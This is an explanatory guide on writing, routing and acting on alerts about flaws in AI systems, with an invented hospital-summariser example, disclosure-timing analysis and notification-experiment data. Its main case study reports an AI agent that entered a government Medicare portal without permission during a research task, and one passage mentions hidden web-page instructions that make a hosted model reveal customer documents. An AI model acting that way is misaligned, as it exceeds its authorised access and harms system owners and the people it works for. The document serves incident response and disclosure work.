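> *Invented example. Reference RC-01, version 1, 13 January 2027*
>
> **For:** the chief medical officer and the manager responsible for Letterlight.
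>
> **From:** Ruth Calloway, lecturer in health informatics, Northmoor University. To verify, call the switchboard number on the university's website. I have no financial interest in Letterlight or its competitors.
>
> **System:** Letterlight 4.1, used through its website with default settings. I tested it on 11 and 12 January 2027.
>
> **What goes wrong:** A summary should list every drug allergy in the letter. When the letter contains a table, the summary sometimes omits the allergy and gives no warning.
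>
> **How often:** This happened with 14 of 200 test letters with a table (7%; 95% interval about 4% to 11%) and none of 200 without one. At 300 letters with tables and allergies a day, expect about 21 omissions a day (range 13 to 34).
>
> **Who could be hurt:** Patients could receive a drug they are allergic to if staff rely on the summary. I know of no injuries so far.
>
> **What to do:**
>
> 1. Today: tell staff to read allergies in the original letter before prescribing.
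> 2. Today, if possible: turn off summaries for letters with tables.
> 3. By 15 January: list the affected letters since you installed version 4.1, and start with patients due a new prescription.
>
> **How to check:** Run the attached test letter five times. At least one summary will probably omit the penicillin allergy. If none does, test at least 42 different letters with tables and allergies.
>
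> **Unknown:** I don't know how your own settings affect the flaw, whether earlier versions have it, or when it will be repaired.
>
> **Who else knows:** The vendor has known since 12 January (case number attached).
>
> **Publication:** On 20 January I will publish a short notice with the product's name and the precautions. I will tell you first if the date changes.
>
> **Contact:** Ruth Calloway, [direct number], 8 am to 8 pm; deputy, [name and number]. Please reply by noon on 14 January with the steps you have taken and the number of letters you have tested.

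The page contains no patient data and nothing that would help an attacker, so the hospital can forward it to its doctors. Calloway should send it as searchable text instead of a scanned image, so that staff can copy the version number and look for it in their records. If she learns more, she should send version 2 of the page with the changes at the top.

### One paragraph for executives

An executive may read only a few lines before deciding whether to act. In those lines, the sender should explain the danger and ask for a decision that the executive can make. For the hospital, the paragraph might read as follows.

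> *Invented example, reference RC-01.* Letterlight, the AI assistant that summarises your hospital's incoming letters, sometimes leaves out a patient's drug allergy. It did so in 14 of 200 test letters that contained a table. A doctor who relies on the summary could prescribe a drug that seriously harms the patient. Please tell clinical staff today to check allergies in the original letter, and put one person in charge of the response. The vendor knows about the flaw but has not announced a repair. A university researcher will publish a short notice on 20 January. For details, see the attached page or call Ruth Calloway on [direct number].

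The paragraph leaves out the interval, the settings and the instructions for testing, because the executive can hand those to someone else. It keeps the number of trials, which takes only a few words and prevents "14 of 200" from turning into "the AI misses allergies" as people pass the message on. It also keeps the reference and the phone number in case someone forwards the paragraph without the page.

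Calloway should write this version herself, because the hospital's staff may drop the detail about tables or turn an untested worry into a finding. She should then compare the two versions line by line, because an executive who finds a stronger claim in the paragraph than on the page has good reason to distrust both.

### Keeping dangerous detail in a separate annex

Some alerts concern flaws that an outsider could exploit, as in the earlier example of a web page whose hidden instructions make a hosted model reveal a customer's documents. The operator only needs to turn off web browsing and can do so without knowing the exact wording of the instructions, so that wording belongs in an annex. The sender encrypts the annex and sends it separately to the people who will repair the flaw, with a stricter Traffic Light Protocol label.

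FLARE-AI similarly gives developers the full technical details and incident databases only what can be public. For child sexual abuse material, child-safety experts consulted for the project recommended that only the proper authorities receive the evidence, and that everyone else receive a report with it removed. A sender should not put such material in an annex, even if it is encrypted.

The annex would normally contain:

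- the exact input that triggers the flaw, with the full outputs
- the session identifiers and times of each test
- any code needed to repeat the tests
- a list of other models on which the input works.

The main page should mention the annex and name who has it, so that an operator's technical staff can ask for access. The page should also make sense without the annex, because most readers will never see it.

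Details can leak into the main page by accident. A screenshot may show part of the hidden instructions, and a file name or an earlier draft left in the document can give away the method. To check for this, the sender can ask a trusted colleague who doesn't know the flaw to try to reproduce it from the main page alone. If the colleague succeeds within an hour, an attacker probably can too.

However, an operator without the annex can't easily test the claim. The developer can help by confirming to its customers that it has reproduced the flaw. If the developer is slow, the sender can demonstrate the flaw on a test account during a video call without showing the input. Neither is as convincing as a test that the operator runs itself. But many organisations can turn off web browsing for a few days with little disruption, so they can reasonably do that on weaker evidence than they would want before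 cancelling a contract.

Letterlight's flaw is of little use to an attacker, so Calloway can attach her test letters for everyone. The letters are about imaginary patients, so attaching them doesn't put anyone's medical details at risk, as attaching real letters would have.

### What carries over from recall letters and safety notices

The American guidelines for recall letters, in eCFR's *Recall communications* (21 CFR 7.49), mostly use "should". They belong to a subpart titled "Guidance on Policy, Procedures, and Industry Responsibilities" (FDA, *Initiation of Voluntary Recalls Under 21 CFR Part 7, Subpart C*). European device makers have less choice, because Article 89 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) requires a field safety notice that identifies the device, explains the risk without understating it and clearly states every action users must take.

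| Element | Recall letter | Field safety notice | Alert about an AI flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Brief and to the point | Enough to protect users without diluting the message | One page, plus attachments |
| Product | Size, lot, code or serial number | Model, serial or lot number, software version | Version, access route, settings and test dates |
| Likelihood | Not listed | Included where appropriate | Rate, interval and number of trials |
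| Action | Stop using and distributing the product; what to do with it | Actions for users, with deadlines where needed | A step that the operator can take before a repair |
| What to leave out | Promotion and irrelevant qualifications | Promotion and anything that plays down the risk | Promotion, exaggeration and dangerous detail |
| Passing it on | To customers who received the product, where appropriate | To anyone affected, inside or outside the organisation | Main page only, unless the sender agrees to more |
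| Reply | Whether the recipient has the product | Receipt and action taken, if the maker asks for a reply | Test result, number of trials and action taken |

The advice to be brief and specific also suits warnings about AI systems, as does the American advice to mark the letter as urgent, follow up with recipients who don't respond, and normally confirm or document phone calls. The recommended telegrams and postage-paid postcards are less suitable today.

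Lot numbers do not work for a hosted model because, unlike a faulty batch of pumps, the model may have changed by the next day. Telling the hospital to stop using the product may not work either, because it might have no other way to get through its letters. An interim measure, such as reading the allergies in the original letters, is often more realistic.

The warning against "irrelevant qualifications" makes it harder for manufacturers, who have a commercial reason to soften bad news, to hide a hazard behind caveats. Outside finders need to apply it with care, because they are more likely to be tempted to make a dramatic claim that gets attention. Calloway's statement that she tested only the default settings is a relevant qualification, because the hospital learns from it what it still has to check.

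The older forms also do less to help a recipient verify the warning. A hospital that receives a recall letter already knows the manufacturer and has little reason to doubt that the company understands its own product. Calloway lacks that standing, so she needs to explain who she is and include a test the hospital can run.

European manufacturers must also send the authority a draft of the notice for comment, except in urgent cases. The notice then goes into a public database. An outside sender has no regulator to review a draft and may need to keep the alert private at first, but can still ask the vendor to correct factual errors. Under the British guidance, manufacturers who hear nothing from the regulator within five days should send the notice anyway, and they need not wait at all if patients need urgent protection. Outside senders could sensibly apply the same limit to the vendor's comments.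 Calloway's alert is urgent, so she should send it to the hospital without waiting for those comments and put any corrections in version 2.

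## From the inbox to the people who can decide

The person who opens an alert can rarely test the flaw or switch off the system. Calloway's page about Letterlight might arrive in the hospital's security mailbox, but only the chief medical officer can tell every doctor to check allergies in the original letter. Several people have to read the alert, believe it and pass it on before it reaches the chief medical officer.

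### The usual path

In a large organisation, an alert usually passes through six stages.

| Stage | What people decide there | Why an alert waits |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Whether the message is a real report, and who should see it | Nobody is watching the mailbox |
| Triage | How urgent it looks, and who should test it | It sits among spam and duplicates, or the reader doesn't know the system |
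| Validation | Whether the organisation's own system has the flaw | Testers lack access, details or a working example |
| Technical owner | How to contain and repair the flaw | Nobody knows who owns the system, or the owner can't interrupt it without permission |
| Executive | Whether to accept the cost of an interim measure | The subject waits for a scheduled meeting or for more facts |
| Board or minister | Whether to check other systems, and what to tell outsiders | Staff are writing and clearing a formal briefing |

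One doctor in a small clinic may do all of this in ten minutes, but in a large organisation the waiting can take longer than the work. If each of the five handovers depends on someone who checks messages once a day, an alert waits 12 hours on average at each one. That adds up to a day before anyone tests the flaw and two and a half days before the board hears of it. Weekends add to the delay, since a message that arrives at 5pm on Friday in a mailbox that staff next open at 9am on Monday waits 64 hours.

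Alerts also get lost at handovers. If the person at each of five handovers forwards 95% of the alerts they should, only 77% reach the top (0.95⁵).

The stages don't have to run in order. The hospital can tell its doctors to check allergies while its technical staff are still testing Letterlight, because the doctors will have wasted little effort if the alert turns out to be wrong.

### The Medicare portal alert

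The best-documented recent case concerns a flaw in a website, not in an AI system the recipient ran. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines gained access without permission to a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, didn't notice. OpenAI later privately warned the agency about the flaw.

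The case is useful here because it shows the route the warning took. In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it, and Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's news site, built a timeline from them. The times below are for eastern Australia.

| Date | Event | Time since OpenAI's email |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent enters the portal | 83 days before |
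| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 29 days before |
| 10 September, 2.42am | OpenAI emails a public mailbox for security tip-offs | – |
| 11 September, 2.12pm | Services Australia's cybersecurity team sees the email | 35.5 hours |
| 14 September | The team starts to validate the report | 4 days |
| 15 September | The team confirms the flaw and rates the impact "low" | 5 days |
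| 15 September, 5.26pm | The Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-intelligence agency, hears of it | Over 5 days |
| 15 September, 6pm | The agency takes the portal offline | Over 5 days |
| 17 September | The agency's security chief briefs the minister's advisers | 7 days |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute hear of it | 9 days |

Other accounts differ on some dates. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) puts OpenAI's discovery on 11 August, which may only reflect the time difference. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), a blog post that draws on The Guardian, dates Services Australia's first contact with OpenAI to 22 September. But the released documents show that the Signals Directorate contacted OpenAI's Australian team on 16 September, and that Services Australia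 held several discussions with the company on 19 September. The 22 September date probably refers to a call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco, which the Directorate had helped schedule for that day.

### The sender's four weeks

OpenAI knew about the incident for at least 29 days before it told the agency. The agency then closed the portal in less than six days. About five-sixths of the time between OpenAI's internal record and the closure therefore passed before OpenAI told the agency.

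According to Information Age, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to "understand more of the facts" before it spoke to those affected. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI gave a similar account in writing, saying it meant to give agencies a detailed report once it had finished investigating.

There is a reasonable case for waiting. OpenAI was searching billions of training and evaluation runs, and some early findings in a search that size will be wrong. A recipient who gets several false alarms may take the next warning less seriously. An agency might also close a service that people depend on and then learn a week later that nothing had happened.

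But the extra time did little to help Services Australia. After four weeks the agency received a five-paragraph email offering a briefing and "supporting evidence as available", and it still had to confirm the flaw with its own testers. Anyone else could have found the same flaw in the meantime. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email, so the agency had no other warning.

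Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI had learned "it is better to inform even with partial information". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that the company now promises to notify affected parties immediately and send regular updates. There is some sign that it can keep this promise. According to Infobae, Kwon said OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another unauthorised access within 48 hours, and he credited new real-time monitoring of its models. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the same inquiry that his company would notify the authorities "within a matter of days, or sooner". Anthropic says it has found no such case in Australia, so its promise remains untested there.

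A partial warning works only if the recipient can tell what is known from what is suspected. Something as short as this would have been enough in August:

> *Invented example.* One of our AI models entered your statistics portal on 18 June without permission. The flaw it used is probably still open. We don't yet know everything the model read. Please restrict access to the portal today. We will phone your security team at 10am tomorrow with an update, even if we have learned nothing new.

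The sender has to keep the promise in the last sentence. Otherwise the recipient can't tell whether silence means the danger has passed or the sender has moved on.

#### The mailbox and the wording

OpenAI also chose a slow channel, the mailbox for members of the public who spot a security problem. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* calls using it legitimate for them but odd for a company of OpenAI's size reporting its own model's error.

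OpenAI had access to much more senior people. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, on 1 September, but neither man raised the breach, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian report relaying The Guardian. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it by then. A deputy prime minister is the wrong recipient for technical details, but his office could have quickly named the right one. The Signals Directorate was another obvious choice, and emailing both it and the agency would have given the warning two chances of being read soon. Kwon conceded that OpenAI should use "all the right channels", so that several parts of government hear at once.

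The email's wording probably didn't help either. OpenAI described the problem as "a security vulnerability" that it had identified while reviewing its models' activity. Staff who look after a tip-off mailbox see reports of vulnerabilities all the time, but they would see far fewer from a company whose own software has already broken in. That fact belonged in the subject line. OpenAI recommended that the responsible team investigate and "assess the changes needed", but gave the agency no deadline or immediate step to take.

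### The recipient's nine days

The email lay unread for 35.5 hours. Services Australia checked the mailbox in what it called a "daily sweep", so nothing should have waited much more than 24 hours. Either nobody did Thursday's sweep or whoever did it missed the email.

The agency already had people who could have read the email sooner. Its Cyber Security Operation Centre works around the clock, and analysts there investigated the flaw through Monday night. If the mailbox had forwarded its messages to that centre, someone could have opened the email before dawn on Thursday.

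The weekend delayed the agency more than the mailbox did. The team began triage on Friday afternoon but didn't start validation until Monday. An outsider's model had already used the flaw, and the email included enough to show it, so the team had less reason to wait than it would with a theoretical weakness in an old statistics portal. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has since said the typical gap between detecting a vulnerability and exploiting it has fallen from two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It isn't clear where his figures come from, but if the new one is even roughly right, a weekend is a long time to leave a known flaw open.

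Once the team started testing, it confirmed the flaw within two days, and the executives agreed the same day to close the portal.

The portal was already offline during the last four days, which the news took to get from the agency to the Prime Minister's office, so that delay didn't leave it exposed. However, OpenAI's models had also been active on several other government sites. Services Australia could close its own website, but it couldn't order other departments to look for the same kind of visitor. If ministers had known on 15 September, they could have started that wider search four days earlier.

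#### What the "low" rating measured

When Services Australia escalated the incident on 15 September, it rated the impact "low". That rating seems fair for the data involved. The portal was separate from Medicare's main systems and held aggregate statistics for researchers, and OpenAI had found no evidence that its model had read patients' records. Marles later called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

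But the rating rested partly on OpenAI's own account. On 18 September the agency's staff were still checking the logs to confirm that the model had done only what the email described. A provisional rating would have been more accurate, and it would have reminded everyone the report was escalated to that the facts might change.

The rating also measured only how much harm the agency had found, and staff still had to decide who else needed to know. Infobae reports that an AI agent had got into a government system without anyone telling it to, and that investigators described this as the first autonomous hack of a government website. The rating scale was based on lost records, so it couldn't reflect that the agent had acted on its own. The briefing for the minister on 18 September said the incident had no regulatory implications, but less than eight weeks later the government promised a new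 law and a new regulator.

A security team can't fairly be expected to predict legislation, but it could easily have added a second score for how far the same cause might reach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, later made much the same distinction. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that he called the incident "minor" for personal privacy but still serious, because a similar one elsewhere could do more damage.

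The difference matters even more for flaws in AI systems. If an AI product put the wrong drug name in one doctor's notes and the doctor caught it in time, the error would rate low. But the product may be making the same error in hundreds of other clinics, and nobody would have a reason to warn those clinics if the rating were based on one patient.

The agency closed the portal that evening despite the low rating. But the rating may explain why the security chief, Garrett McDonald, planned to tell the minister's office two days later at a "regular catchup". The minister, Katy Gallagher, asked for an urgent meeting when she heard.

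#### The late call to the AI Safety Institute

Australia had launched an AI Safety Institute earlier in 2026, but nobody at Services Australia contacted it during the first nine days. On the afternoon of Saturday 19 September, someone in Gallagher's office texted McDonald to ask whether the agency had involved the institute. He replied that it had not, because the first effort had gone into "verification, mitigation and hunt", and he offered to speak to the institute the following week. The adviser suggested Monday, "as we will get asked when they were advised". The institute's general manager contacted McDonald soon afterwards.

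McDonald's order of priorities is easy to defend, because the institute couldn't have repaired the website and the people who could were busy. But someone outside the technical team could have made the phone call in a few minutes, and a specialist might have asked on the first day what else the agent had been looking for and which other sites it had tried. The adviser's reason for the call was also weak, since it had more to do with how the delay would look than with what the institute could contribute.

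When an alert concerns an AI system, the organisation should call an outside expert at triage. Its security team may know how to test a website but not how many trials it takes to see a flaw that appears 7% of the time. Few hospitals have an AI institute to call, but the vendor's technical staff or a university department might be able to help.

#### Time spent guessing about publication

On 18 September a member of Gallagher's staff saw news reports that OpenAI would disclose some incidents within six business days and others within 12. Nobody in the office knew whether the Medicare breach was one of those incidents. McDonald said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. The ministers' staff and the agency's lawyers spent part of a busy day on a question that OpenAI could have answered with one sentence in its email.

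#### What a reporting law would change

If Australia's planned reporting law requires immediate notice, it could have prevented most of the sender's 29-day delay, but it would not have made anyone open the mailbox on Thursday.

The government seems to accept that its own handling of warnings needs to improve. HeadTopics reports that it will clarify what it expects agencies to report and escalate, because Services Australia took four days to tell the Signals Directorate. That count starts when staff read the email, which had arrived more than five days before the Directorate was told. The government published the official review's 18 recommendations but not its findings, so how the review judged the agency is unknown.

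### Alerts that stall inside an organisation

OpenAI has also been slow to handle a report from outside. In September 2026 the Objective-See Foundation, a security nonprofit, used OpenAI's official bug-bounty programme to report a bug that could expose a ChatGPT user's private chat history on a device an attacker had already compromised. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), carried by DT Next, the submission stalled there. It reached the right engineers only after Patrick Wardle, an analyst at the foundation, contacted friends at OpenAI and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey. All of them responded, and OpenAI fixed the bug and paid the foundation $500.

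OpenAI's spokesman said that the company acts immediately on flaws that independent researchers raise. Wardle's account is hard to reconcile with this, unless he meant that the company acts immediately once an engineer sees the report. The account comes from one researcher, and the newspaper that published it is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the details are specific and the lawsuit has no obvious bearing on them.

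The engineers and Stuckey were willing to act once they heard, so the fault most likely lies in intake or triage. Wardle got round it because he knew people, but a lecturer like Calloway might not, and her report could have stayed in the queue. Reporting through personal contacts can also hide the fault, because the bug gets fixed and nobody asks why the official route failed. When an executive gets a report through a friend, they should ask for the original case number and find out where the first report stalled.

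The credit-reporting company Equifax had the opposite problem in 2017, when it sent a warning to many people but missed those responsible for acting on it. On 8 March the US government's computer emergency team warned companies about a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used tool for building websites. The next day, Equifax's security staff emailed the warning to more than 400 people and told them to install the patch within 48 hours, according to the House Oversight Committee's 2018 report on the breach. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, reported the same year that the email did not reach the people who had to install the patch because the mailing list was out of date. A scan a week later also failed to find the flaw on the website where consumers disputed errors in their credit files. Attackers got in through that website in May and stole personal data on more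 than 145 million people.

Equifax later dismissed a senior executive who had received the email and not forwarded it. That seems to misdiagnose the failure, because each of 400 recipients can reasonably assume that the message concerns someone else, and an executive several levels above the engineers may not know which of their systems use a particular tool. If the security team had kept a list of systems and their owners, and asked every owner to reply "patched", "not affected" or "need help", the missing reply from the disputes website's owner would have been obvious within two days.

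The same problem can arise with an AI product. A hospital's IT department may have installed Letterlight, the records department may pay for it, and the doctors may be the only ones who read its summaries. Unless someone has already written down who is responsible for it, all three can receive an alert and each wait for another to act.

### Designing an intake

An organisation that runs AI systems can prevent most of these delays by preparing before any alert arrives. It needs an address that someone monitors, a deadline for replies, a deputy for each decision-maker, a rule for when to wake an executive, and a person with authority to suspend the system.

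Messages sent to the reporting address should go to staff who are on duty day and night. In a hospital that may be the IT service desk or the duty manager. Checking the mailbox more often helps, but a phone number for urgent reports helps more, because a caller finds out at once whether anyone is there. The people who answer need a list of each AI system's owner, the vendor's emergency contact and the steps for switching off each feature. They only need to recognise a possible warning and pass it to the owner, without judging whether the flaw is real.

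**The acknowledgement clock** starts when the message arrives, not when someone reads it. Otherwise the 35.5 hours in the Medicare mailbox wouldn't count as a delay. A hospital could promise that a person will reply to an urgent report within four hours, and to any other within one working day. The reply should give a case number, a name and the time of the next update. An automatic receipt doesn't count as a reply, because it shows only that the mailbox works. If the deadline passes without a reply, the sender knows to try another contact. Six days passed between OpenAI's email and the first recorded approach to the company from the Australian side, and a published deadline would have given OpenAI a reason to phone on the first day.

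A named deputy covers for a system's owner during holidays, illness and sleep. Suppose the owner answers an urgent call within an hour 90% of the time. If the deputy is equally reliable and the two are unavailable independently of each other, the chance that at least one answers is 99%. The real figure will be lower if they are often away at the same time, such as at the same conference, so the organisation should choose a deputy whose timetable differs from the owner's. Someone also needs to ring the numbers every few months to check them, because contact details can be wrong, as they were on Equifax's mailing list.

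**The waking rule** should take the decision away from a nervous junior at 3am. The person on duty could call an executive at once if either of these is true:

- waiting until the office opens could lead to a serious injury, or give an attacker who is already using the flaw more time, and the person on duty can't prevent it alone
- the sender or a journalist will publish before the office opens.

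The rule should require a plausible report and a harm that needs an immediate response, but not proof that the flaw is real, because validation may take days. Executives who are often woken unnecessarily will eventually stop answering, so the organisation should review the calls every few months and tighten the rule's wording if most were unnecessary. It should never reprimand someone for a false alarm if the call met the rule.

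**Authority to suspend** matters most, because the other steps only bring the alert to a person who may still have to ask permission. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Defending against AI enabled cyber attacks* supports this. It recommends that organisations appoint a named executive who is accountable for risks from AI, including their own use of it. It also recommends that the board accept in advance that internet-facing services will sometimes be briefly unavailable while staff repair vulnerabilities. A duty manager who knows the board has accepted such outages is more likely to order one.

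A rough calculation can show when to suspend a system. Let p be the chance that the flaw is real, H the expected harm from a day's use if it is, and C the cost of suspending the system for a day. Suspension makes sense when p × H is greater than C, or when p is greater than C/H. Suppose, for illustration, that closing a statistics portal costs $1,000 a day and leaving a real flaw open costs $50,000. The agency should then close the portal once it thinks the report has more than a 2% chance of being right. A credible email can be enough to justify that before the agency validates the report. By this reasoning, Services Australia could have closed its portal on Friday afternoon.

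For software that ranks emergency patients, suspension may be nearly as dangerous as the flaw. If a day without the software does $40,000 of harm, against the same $50,000 from the flaw, the hospital should wait until it is at least 80% sure the flaw is real. It is better to reduce the harm of suspension in advance by keeping a paper procedure ready and practising it. Switching off one feature also does less harm than switching off the whole product. The duty manager's authority could last 24 hours, after which an executive has to extend the suspension or end it.

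#### An executive who owns the response

England's National Patient Safety Alerts show how to give one senior person responsibility for a warning. National bodies have used them since 2019 for serious risks to patients. Each alert lists the actions health organisations must take, with a deadline, and calls for an executive leader to coordinate the work. Organisations report through a national system when they have finished. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, can take action against those that fail to comply.

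A hospital could treat a confirmed alert about an AI system in the same way. One executive would be responsible for the response, and nobody would close the case until that executive had signed a record of what staff had done. This would make it harder for a warning to get lost between departments, as it could with Letterlight.

The Patient Safety Alert model covers only the second half of the path, after the evidence has been checked. A national body does that before it issues an alert, so a chief executive doesn't need to ask whether the sender is genuine. A warning from a stranger still has to pass triage and validation. If executives had to sign off every message in the mailbox, the signature would soon become a formality. The executive should take over once staff have confirmed the flaw, or earlier if the waking rule applies.

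#### The Letterlight alert under these rules

Suppose Calloway's page arrives at the hospital at 7pm on Wednesday 13 January. The duty manager reads it within half an hour, replies with a case number and looks up Letterlight's owner, who is on a flight. The deputy answers and runs the attached test letter five times. The allergy is missing from two of the summaries.

Doctors will prescribe drugs overnight, and the duty manager can't tell them how to prescribe, so the waking rule applies. The chief medical officer takes the call at home and has a message sent to every ward telling doctors to read allergies in the original letter. The duty manager turns off summaries for letters with tables. Both measures are in place by 9pm, though nobody yet knows why tables cause the omissions.

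The Medicare email took from early on a Thursday until Tuesday evening to produce a similar result. At that pace, Letterlight would process four more working days of post and, at 21 omissions a day, leave an allergy out of about 84 more summaries.

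## What experiments show about which warnings are acted on

When computer-security researchers email thousands of website operators about a flaw, typically a quarter or fewer repair it, and some of those would have repaired it without a warning. Researchers have measured this by finding many sites with the same flaw, warning a random selection, and scanning all of them for several weeks to see which ones changed.

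*Hey, You Have a Problem* describes warnings that Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues sent in January 2016 about two kinds of website flaw. Some sites ran an old version of WordPress, a tool for building websites, and could repair the flaw by installing an update. Others had bugs of their own that let an attacker run code in a visitor's browser. As far as the researchers knew, the owners had never heard of these bugs, and no ready-made patch existed. Judging the result requires comparing the warned sites with those that received no warning.

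A month later, 25.8% of the warned WordPress sites had repaired the flaw, but so had 23.3% of the unwarned ones, largely through routine updates. Among sites with their own bugs, which nobody had known about, 12.6% of the warned sites had made the repair, against 2.2% of the unwarned ones. The warnings therefore added about 2.5 percentage points for WordPress and about 10 for the sites with their own bugs, even though warned WordPress sites were repaired about twice as often.

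### Five experiments with an unwarned group

Other experiments used a similar design. Li, Durumeric and colleagues (*You've Got Vulnerability*, 2016) notified thousands of parties about security problems in their networks, such as exposed industrial controllers. Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues returned to the subject in 2017 (*Didn't You Hear Me?*), trying six kinds of email to sites that ran outdated WordPress software or exposed a Git folder, which holds a program's source code and sometimes its passwords. Zeng, Li and colleagues (*Fixing HTTPS Misconfigurations at Scale*, 2019) warned sites about weak or broken encryption settings and compared messages from Google with messages from a university.

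For *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web* (2020), Maass, Stöver and colleagues wrote to German website owners who used Google Analytics without shortening visitors' IP addresses. A German court had found that this breached privacy law, and owners could fix it by changing a setting.

The table's repair rate for Li and colleagues comes from *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025), which reviews ten such campaigns. The comparison with unwarned systems comes from Zeng and colleagues.

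| Experiment | Sites or systems | Repaired after a warning | Repaired without one | Warnings that never arrived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | About 310,000 | Up to 18% | Less than 10 points lower | Warnings covered 80% to nearly 100% of systems, depending on the flaw |
| Stock and colleagues, 2016, WordPress | 43,865 | 25.8% | 23.3% | 50% at standard addresses such as info@; 9% at addresses from the domain register |
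| Stock and colleagues, 2016, sites' own bugs | 925 | 12.6% | 2.2% | 28% and 8% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2017, exposed Git folder | 9,721 | 24.1% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| Stock and colleagues, 2017, WordPress | 14,815 | 16.5% | 14.2% | 15.3% |
| Zeng and colleagues, 2018 round | About 29,000 | 7% to 34%, depending on the setting | Less than 10 points lower | 3% of the university's emails |
| Maass and colleagues | 4,754 | 56.6% | 9.2% | Researchers collected every address by hand to limit this |

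The last column counts mostly bounced emails. It leaves out emails that spam filters silently discarded, so the real losses are larger. In the 2016 experiment, the researchers also found no address in the domain register for about 19% of the sites they had meant to contact that way.

The German result is far higher than the others. The flaw being reported was unusually easy to fix, and the researchers spent an average of 75 seconds per site looking up contact details. They also used letters and legal arguments, which the other large campaigns did not.

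### Where the warnings get lost

In the 2017 experiment, Stock and colleagues put their institution's logo in the email, and when the recipient's mail program loaded the logo, they could tell that someone had opened the message. The email described the problem briefly and linked to a full report, and the researchers also recorded who opened the report. The table follows one group, 1,548 sites with an exposed Git folder, from sending to repair.

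| Stage | Sites remaining | Share lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 1,548 | – |
| Delivered | About 1,340 | 13% |
| Opened | 490 | 63% |
| Full report viewed | 129 | 74% |
| Repaired | 96 | 26% |

The delivered figure is based on the assumption that this group had the average bounce rate. Viewing the report is used as a proxy for believing the warning, which can't be observed directly. A reader who suspected a scam would be unlikely to follow the link.

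The largest drop, about 850 sites, came between delivery and opening. Spam filters probably explain much of this. The researchers saw an opened email at only 10% of the sites whose mail went to Google, compared with 45% of those that used Microsoft's servers. Some people may also have read the email with images turned off, which the researchers could not detect, so at least 490 sites opened it.

The 74% loss at the next stage is less serious than it looks, because some readers evidently learned enough from the email alone. Of the 361 sites where someone opened the email but not the report, 24% still repaired the flaw, nearly twice the rate among unwarned sites. In all, 374 of the 1,548 warned sites repaired the flaw. Going by the unwarned group, about 201 would have done so without a warning, so the email caused roughly 173 repairs, or one for every nine sites warned.

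Most people who read the full report acted on it. At least 72% of the Git site owners who viewed it made the repair, whichever email they had received, but only about a third of the WordPress owners who viewed it repaired their sites. When the researchers asked the rest why they hadn't, six of the 15 who replied didn't think the repair was necessary.

Most senders, then, will gain more from getting the message opened than from improving the evidence in the attachment. For example, Calloway's careful page about Letterlight can't help a hospital if the hospital's mail server files it as spam.

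### Email, letter or telephone

Email is the only cheap way to reach thousands of operators, and every campaign in the table except Maass and colleagues' relied on it. In 2017 Stock and colleagues also tried other channels for sites that had not reacted to their emails. They looked up contact details by hand and approached 364 sites.

| Channel | Sites contacted | Report viewed | Repaired after viewing |
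|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone | 46 | 8 | 4 |
| Letter | 67 | 10 | 6 |
| Website contact form | 69 | 8 | 5 |
| Social media | 91 | 12 | 4 |
| Email to an address on the site | 91 | 0 | 0 |

This follow-up had no unwarned group, and the numbers are too small to rank the channels. Still, given the zero for email, a second email to a better address seems to be a poor way to try again with someone who ignored the first.

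The work took about 60 hours, or three hours per repair, and the researchers concluded that it took too much time to be worthwhile for larger numbers of sites. That conclusion is reasonable for a minor website bug. But three hours is very little to spend on fixing a flaw that could lead to a patient getting the wrong drug, and a sender with 20 hospitals to warn should phone all of them.

In Germany, Maass and colleagues found a repair rate as high as 76.3% among owners who received a letter from a university law group, compared with 33.9% for emails from computer scientists that warned about privacy. Each rate belongs to a particular combination of medium, sender and wording, so the 42-point gap is not the effect of paper alone, although Chen and van der Ham-de Vos list these as the rates for letters and emails in general. Letters are also easier to address in Germany, where the law requires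 nearly every website to publish a current postal address. Of the 67 letters that Stock and colleagues sent around the world, 18 came back.

### University, company or intermediary

People say they care who is writing to them. In the survey that followed the 2017 experiment, 14 respondents said they didn't know the sender or had no reason to trust it, and one wrote that they "had to google you to know it was not phishing". Zeng and colleagues asked recipients to rate how trustworthy the message they received was on a seven-point scale. Google's messages averaged 5.3 and the university's 4.3.

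This preference is much harder to see in the repair rates. Zeng and colleagues' comparison found no significant difference between the two senders, although Google's messages went to people who had signed up for them. Digital signatures, which let recipients verify the sender, didn't help in 2017 either. Of the Git sites that received a signed email, 22.5% made the repair, compared with 25.8% of those that received the same email unsigned. Few people answered either survey, and those who did had noticed a message, so their answers may not reflect everyone else's views. Senders should still make their identity easy to check, but they shouldn't expect a well-known name to help if nobody opens the warning.

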